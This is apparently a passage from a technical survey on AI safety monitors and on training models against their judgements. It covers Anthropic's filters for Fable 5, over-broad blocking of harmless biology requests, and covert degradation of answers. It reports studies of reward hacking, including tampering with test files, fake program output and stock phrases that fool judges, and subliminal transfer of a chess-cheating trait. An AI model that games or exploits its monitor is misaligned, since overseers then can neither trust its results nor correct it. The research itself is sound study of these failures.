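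The first stage checked every exchange, and about 10% went on to the second stage. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage model. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as 33 second-stage checks, while the second stage ran 10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although much of that reduction came from a newer and better optimised second-stage model.

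Because the first stage used most of the remaining compute, the final version replaced its small model with a probe, which reads activations that Claude has already computed. Training a probe for use during generation is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the harmless opening they share.

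Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's raw score there:

weight of position *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

If an exchange had two positions, with raw scores of −3 and 2, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If it confidently flags a passage in a harmless exchange, that mistake gets a high weight, as it should, because one flag is enough to cut off an answer. The raw scores were also averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger a flag.

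When the probe escalates an exchange, the system takes a weighted average of the two raw scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second-stage classifier. On stored attacks, a similar combination worked better than either monitor alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than a second language model's scores did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this test on the same data they used to evaluate the combination, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

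The paper compares four systems. Serious weaknesses here are methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
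| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and well established. If the system in the first row still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, during which the filter scored exchanges without blocking any. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than the new design, perhaps the training data or the thresholds. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests the filter correctly flagged. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, *b* can't be much above 0.05%, but the figure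 doesn't measure *a*.

Evidence on *a* has to come from the red-teamers, who found some weaknesses in every version. The final system had the lowest rate, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The payment rules and test questions also changed between rounds. The final system may be harder to get past than the first, but these counts aren't enough to establish that.

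### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic took a much broader approach in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using Claude's outputs to train a competing model). The system sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user when this happened.

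Earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because the new model could do useful work on real research tasks, and well-resourced groups might want that help for dangerous projects. The company therefore rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. It acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal and reported that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists would be affected much more often, because the filters stopped most of what they would ask.

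Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach a "safety margin". The classifier is set to block even requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. Anthropic accepted a high *b* to get a low *a*. With this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter may also reach only harmless material.

The same trade-off came up again within weeks. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity filter, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users on June 12. The model returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

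### Visible and hidden filtering

One of Fable 5's safeguards applied to requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that at launch the model still answered these requests, but that Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

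Researchers and developers objected within hours. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories. The programmer Simon Willison, who published details of the change, welcomed the end of the invisible filter but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

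Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards protected an American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. These reasons support having a filter but don't necessarily justify hiding it. The usual argument for secrecy is that people testing a filter can learn from a notice which of their attempts it caught.

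Secretly weakening answers harms honest users, who can't tell a weakened answer from the model's best answer and may build on it or give up on an approach that would have worked. This would happen to about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, but nobody working in the field could know which of their own requests were affected. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called the visible filters frustrating but consistent and the hidden one damaging.

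Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while limiting others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power between them. Making the filter visible did not address this objection.

A visible filter also helps the developer measure *b*, since users can report harmless requests that it blocked. Users rarely report misses, because someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it. A developer who relies on user reports will therefore hear much more about the filter being too strict than about it being too loose.

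Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for switching flagged requests to a weaker model. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can trigger it. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning are refused rather than sent to another model.

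If the filter blocks a cybersecurity request before the answer starts, the user pays nothing. Anthropic does charge for requests blocked at that point in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filter. It chose these categories because their false alarm rates are the lowest, but users still pay when the filter blocks a harmless request by mistake.

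### What the August rewrite changed

In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a new classifier had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the company did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

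The announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, meaning content with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but gives no figure. The 85% is the relative fall in all biology switches, including those Anthropic wanted, so it isn't a false alarm rate. The announcement also doesn't report how many of the remaining switches are mistakes.

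A fall in switches can't show whether a filter has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 biology requests include ten harmful ones, and that the old filter reroutes 9,000 requests, including all ten. An 85% cut leaves 1,350 rerouted requests, whether those include all ten harmful ones, so that *a* is zero, or only five, so that *a* is 50%. A developer could get the same cut by loosening the old classifier's threshold, although Anthropic's description of the retraining suggests that the company did more than that.

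### The effect on outside tests

The filters also made it hard for outsiders to measure the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testing organisations handled this before the June suspension. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter stopped. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

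Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's correct answers and the second counts blocked questions as wrong. The 37.6-percentage-point gap between them is the share of questions that the filter stopped and Opus 4.8 then got right. The filter therefore stopped at least 37.6% of the test. If all of these exam questions are harmless, *b* on this material was at least 0.376.

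The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the overall figure alone would not have shown the effect on science.

These filters were visible to people, but automated tests could easily miss them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recorded a change of model in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Through the API, a blocked question got a refusal by default, and each tester had to decide whether to send it to Opus 4.8.

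### Blocking more or releasing later

Anthropic defends the broad filter by arguing that the only realistic alternative was to wait for a more precise biology classifier, which it estimates would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. People who wanted help with software or office work got the model sooner, and people with biology questions still got an answer from Opus. The company also judged that a single serious misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so even many false alarms might be worth accepting.

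*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests in users' daily work set off the filters and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The blocking became a running joke, and in August one observer quipped that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

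Blocking is easiest to defend for professional virology, where harmful and legitimate requests can look alike. It is harder to defend for questions about symptoms or schoolwork, which a rewritten policy and new training data let through within two months. Unpredictable blocking also makes users lose work when a session stops halfway. If they knew a topic was closed, they could choose another tool at the start.

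By November, Anthropic had changed how it handled the trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the purpose more broadly, as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. Fable 5's imprecise filter had mainly affected people whose requests it wrongly stopped, whereas the pause delays access for everyone waiting for the next model, including those who would never have set off the filter.

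## Using the monitor's judgements to fine-tune the generator

Filtering out bad answers does not make the generator less likely to write them. To reduce how often it does, a developer can use the monitor's judgements to change the generator's weights. They can fine-tune it on the answers the monitor accepts, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or use the monitor's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The choice of method determines how much the generator learns from the monitor's judgements and how the monitor's mistakes affect it.

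### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The generator, or a stronger model acting as its teacher, writes one or more answers to each question. The monitor accepts or rejects each answer, and the developer discards the rejected ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers then makes the generator more likely to produce similar ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 30 of the 660 that the monitor accepts are wrong, so 4.5% of the training examples would be wrong, compared with 30% without the monitor.

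The generator learns only from the text of the accepted answers. It doesn't see the rejected answers, or why or how narrowly the accepted ones passed. A random wrong rejection therefore only makes the training set smaller, which does little harm. But if the monitor regularly rejects correct answers written as decimals, decimals disappear from the training set and the generator will use them less.

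Wrong acceptances do more damage, and they are most common on the hardest questions. When *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, only 19% of accepted answers are right on questions that the generator gets right 5% of the time, as calculated earlier. If a developer kept sampling until every question had an accepted answer, most of the training answers to the hardest questions would be wrong. Leaving out questions with a low acceptance rate avoids many of these errors, but the generator then learns less about hard questions.

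This method suits a slow or expensive monitor, because the monitor judges each answer once, before training starts. People can also inspect the finished dataset, and the generator can't adapt to the monitor during training.

### Preference pairs

For preference pairs, the generator writes two answers to the same prompt and the monitor picks the better one. The developer usually trains a reward model, also called a preference model, on many such choices. It gives each answer a score, and the sigmoid function turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

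P(A is better than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until the probabilities computed from them match the monitor's choices between pairs of outputs. The reward model's score then serves as the reward for training the generator with reinforcement learning. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the generator on the pairs themselves.

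Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a monitor that scores every answer too high by the same amount causes no error here. But the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, so training favours one even when both are wrong. Pairs work best for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, where a judge can tell which of two answers is better but has no fixed standard for a pass.

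### Constitutional AI and what followed it

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI judgements to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without human labels of harm. Humans guided the training on harm through 16 short written principles for each stage and a few worked examples.

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The same model then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it to advise against the idea because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The model went through this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions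 were still generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful. Each label was a probability rather than a choice of one answer. If the judging model gave answer A a probability of 0.42 and answer B 0.18, the label would be 0.42/0.60, or 70% for A. Bai and colleagues mixed the 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's score as the reward.

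Probabilities worked much better as labels than 0s and 1s, which Bai and colleagues attributed to the probabilities being well calibrated. In the formula above, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, whereas an overconfident label of 1 pushes the two scores apart without limit. When the judging model reasoned in writing first, it usually settled on one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the score difference at 0.41, stopped the trained models from giving extreme responses.

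Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explain their objection over ones that dodge the question, while the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging. With too much training, the new models became overly harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

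Anthropic has built on this method since 2023. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company says Claude now uses this document to write training conversations and answers and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. Its announcement gives no figures on how accurate the rankings are. The old constitution listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Anthropic wants particular behaviour, which the company expects will help models handle situations that no rule covers. This constitution is separate from the lists of permitted and restricted content behind Anthropic's classifiers. Gunjal and colleagues tested a different form of AI judgement, using rubrics with separate criteria for each prompt.

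### Reinforcement learning with the score as reward

In reinforcement learning, the monitor judges the generator's new answers at every step of training. GRPO, the method introduced earlier, turns the scores into advantages, which set the direction and strength of each answer's effect on the weights:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, where three of eight answers earn a reward, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted answer gets about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.29, and the update makes its faulty reasoning more probable too. A correct answer that the monitor rejects gets −0.77, so the update discourages it instead of merely leaving it out.

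The size of the advantage depends on how many answers in the group pass:

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A mistake therefore has the strongest effect when it is the exception in its group. A single wrong acceptance on a hard question gets +2.65, and a single wrong rejection on an easy one gets −2.65. If the generator can't solve a question, a monitor with an *a* of 0.1 will still accept at least one of its eight answers 57% of the time, and the update will then favour a wrong answer.

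*Checking the Checkers* describes two variants of the method. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone accepted answer counts 1.4 times as much as each of three accepted answers would, instead of about twice as much. DAPO drops groups in which every answer has the same reward, since the generator learns nothing from them.

If the monitor gives graded scores, adding the same amount to every score in a group or doubling them all doesn't change the advantages. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four answers score 0.80 and four score 0.81, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed. When a judge's scores vary by a few hundredths for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, the generator can learn from that variation.

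The generator receives only the monitor's scores, without its reasons. But the monitor scores the generator's latest answers at every step, so training can find what raises the score by trial and error. This lets the generator go beyond the examples in any fixed dataset, but also lets it find weaknesses in the monitor. Reinforcement learning is therefore the best choice when the monitor is fast and hard to fool and the generator already gets some answers right. If the generator never answers correctly, it is rewarded only when the monitor makes a mistake.

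### Probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs so many judgements that the most accurate monitor can be too expensive to use. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false factual claims, or hallucinations. They estimated that scoring the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps. Scoring them with probes that read a model's activations cost about $3,800.

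The system uses four probes, all trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Gemma writes a long answer, one probe marks the text of each factual claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If a claim is flagged, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a reply. The third and fourth probes score retractions and corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in words, so a reply that scores well on the probe but makes no sense gets a low reward.

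During training, the two reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the replies. The trained model could therefore influence its reward only through the words it wrote, not by changing its own activations. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a model can learn such changes when a probe's verdict reduces its reward. Even with a frozen copy, a model could learn wording that misleads the probe, and Prasad and colleagues accept that this might happen with longer training. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though this comparison came from a single run.

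The paper reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations for the whole system, with the probes still running after training. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 replies, used the probes to choose one, and inserted it into the answer before Gemma continued. The trained model on its own accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for 13, and the other 35 came from Gemma making fewer false claims after corrections had appeared in its text.

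The reduction was 31% when the system wrote corrections but didn't insert them. Gemma without fine-tuning achieved a similar reduction with the detection probes and inserted corrections, so fine-tuning isn't necessary for much of the benefit.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its gain did not come from saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The detection probes still missed 44% of the false claims. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so some of the improvement could reflect Gemini's errors, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

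### Bad examples that pass the filter

Developers often fine-tune a model on accepted answers first and then use reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed this order with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The monitor was a test program, which a model could pass by tampering with the files instead of solving the puzzle, a form of reward hacking. The researchers could also check the arithmetic directly, but kept that check out of training so that it would measure the true success rate.

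OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, contained reward hacking, which o4-mini sometimes did unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. The filter would have looked excellent in an audit of precision, since 98.8% of the examples it accepted were sound.

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without these examples. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned those six on the filtered examples and ran reinforcement learning again. This time two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, and their ability to solve the puzzle honestly collapsed. The other four cheated much less or hardly at all.

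All six models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, so testing the fine-tuned models then would probably have missed the problem. The GRPO formula may explain how such a small tendency could grow. If one of eight attempts cheats and the other seven fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65.

Some of the models that resisted may have seen too few bad examples. In another experiment with training sets of 2,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time even when only 5% of the examples contained cheating. The training also increased cheating on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a judge classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as cheating before the training and 38% after it.

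The filter failed because it used the same test that later determined the rewards. When the researchers instead removed the cheating examples by checking the arithmetic directly, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. They tested this on only one model, but the remedy is practical because the more trusted check has to run only once, on a fixed set of examples.

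### Traits that filtering cannot remove

A dataset can also pass on an unwanted trait even when every example in it is harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer instructs a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The developer then fine-tunes a student model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

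Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind this. Whatever gives the teacher its preference also slightly changes the probabilities of its other outputs, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those outputs, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's. The filter can't detect this because no individual number is suspicious.

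Some of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues made artificial number lists that matched the teacher's frequencies but were otherwise random. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must also matter in OLMo.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments with animal preferences, which are harmless, can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or just the concept it favours. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying behaviour, cheating at chess. They modified a Qwen model so that it cheated in nearly every game against a chess program, had it write 100,000 number lists, and trained unmodified copies of the model on them. The copies tried to cheat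 in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat.

The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number as well as the numbers it chose, which gave them far more information than ordinary filtered fine-tuning does. But the effect also appeared with text alone. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions, removing any that mentioned spelling or counting. Training on those answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44%. In another experiment, a teacher learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists partly learned the rule, but with text alone this took millions of lists.

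Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 13% of the time without one, close to the original model's 9%. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

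Evidence on transfer between different models is also mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, but when students trained on number lists, it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. With Pythia models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from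 the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how much this matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied. The risk is probably greatest when one version of a model writes training data for the next and both start from the same base model. The developer then has to check both the teacher and its outputs for unwanted behaviour, since a monitor that reads one example at a time can't detect this kind of signal. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk but may not remove it. The developer also needs to test the student both after fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning, because the cheating in Khalifa's experiment became visible only at the second stage.

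## How the monitor's errors pass into the trained model

In reinforcement learning, whether the generator can learn to cause the monitor's mistakes affects the trained model more than how often the monitor is wrong. This is why some monitors that rarely err at the start ruin the models they train, even though others that make many mistakes still train good ones.

### Random errors slow learning

A random error depends on nothing in the question or the answer except whether the answer is right. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The monitor rewards a right answer with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*, so

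expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward = *a* + J × true reward

Every answer's reward includes the constant *a*, so *a* cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The true difference between right and wrong answers remains, multiplied by J.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, J is 0.7. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. If 40% of the answers are right, the overall average is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48, which puts right answers 0.42 above the average and wrong ones 0.28 below it. With a perfect monitor these distances would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the errors shrink both by 30%. If J were 0, right and wrong answers would receive the same average reward, and the generator would learn nothing about correctness. If J were negative, wrong answers would receive more, and training would make the generator worse.

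GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which changes the speed further. Rad and colleagues show that, on average,

advantage of right answers − advantage of wrong answers = J/σ

When 40% of answers are right, this gap is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect monitor, so the generator learns at 69% of full speed. When only 5% are right, the gap is 1.65 instead of 4.59, and the speed falls to 36%. With so few right answers, wrong acceptances make the rewards vary much more than the right answers alone would, and GRPO shrinks the advantages in response. The same *a* and *b* therefore slow learning more on hard questions.

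Under certain assumptions, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect monitor, and the monitor's errors only delay it. These assumptions are that the errors are random, J stays positive throughout training, the generator already gets some answers right, each update is small, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

That last condition often fails because many developers add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. With a lower J, accuracy at that point is lower, and training for longer doesn't raise it. Even without a penalty, a lower J produces a worse model after a fixed number of training steps.

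### How well the formula holds

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the verdicts of a test suite at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate verdicts. With error rates of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, it reached 18.6%, or 73% of the full gain, close to the J of 0.7. When both error rates were 0.5, J was 0 and the model reached 13.4%. When J was −0.1, it fell to 0.16%.

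Of two monitors with a J of 0.3, the one whose only errors were wrong rejections led to 16.0%, and the one whose only errors were wrong acceptances led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their result for late training, but under that result a monitor with no wrong rejections should do better, and here it did worse. The formula for the gap explains the difference better, because when 12.8% of answers are right, J/σ is 1.56 for the first monitor and 0.68 for the second.

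Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For each problem, they reversed every test result for all 16 answers with a chosen probability. On average, the trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of training without added errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Its best score was 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. These results don't establish a safe limit, because validation used only 90 problems and the margin of error at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

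Reversing a whole group is also a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so an answer that should get +1.29 gets −1.29. If this happens to 20% of groups and the other 80% contain no errors, the average advantage for that answer is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29, or +0.77, which still has the correct sign.

At the same error rate, the monitor's errors did more damage when they affected individual answers than when they affected whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed the verdicts on 10% of whole groups. With 16 answers per group, reversing 10% of individual verdicts would put at least one error in 81% of groups. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs. Real monitors probably fall between the two patterns, since *Checking the Checkers*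 cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight answers to the same question.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the generator. In one study that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but left out clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

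### Errors the generator can learn to cause

Suppose the monitor with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 also accepts 95% of answers that contain a certain phrase, whether or not they solve the problem. Answers with the phrase receive an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for all answers and 0.90 for right ones. Their average advantage is about +0.94, higher than the +0.84 for right answers, so each update makes the phrase more common.

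An audit before training would probably miss this weakness. If one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, *a* rises only from 0.2000 to about 0.2008. Once every answer contains it, the monitor accepts 95% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, so *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.05 and J is 0. The reward is then at its highest, and the generator has stopped learning to solve problems.

This is an exploitable error, a systematic error that the generator can use to gain reward. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the question or answer, such as its format, and not all of them are exploitable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on the first attempt after training.

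| Fault built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
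| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. If the checker rejected a particular format, the generators could avoid it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen's learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

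The wrong acceptances led either to a plateau, where accuracy stopped improving too early, or to a collapse. With "Certainly", the models started their answers with the word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the rewards gave the models little to learn from. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, and the reward reinforced this habit until it replaced the calculation.

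Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect monitor would give to answers containing the phrase. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the others. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as the fault. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one did no harm, because the true reward discouraged them before they could spread. For example, two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14. The final reward fell to 0.02 with the phrase that initially appeared in 12.8% of answers, but was 0.89 with the one that initially appeared in 5.9%.

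A lower error rate could even give a worse result. A checker that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the right one caused a plateau. When the researchers limited it to approximate answers on one side, either too high or too low, the models did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it seems to have pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

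How reliably the fault works also matters. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. In the earlier example, a phrase that the monitor accepts half the time earns 0.50, slightly above the average of 0.48. Once the generator gets more than 43% of answers right, the average passes 0.50 and training starts to discourage the phrase. The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models did not affect it.

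These were artificial faults in a simple task, but *Checking the Checkers* describes similar results with real monitors. In one study, a generator trained against a judge that accepted certain stock phrases produced one of those phrases in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed. When a process reward model was used to reward whole answers, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

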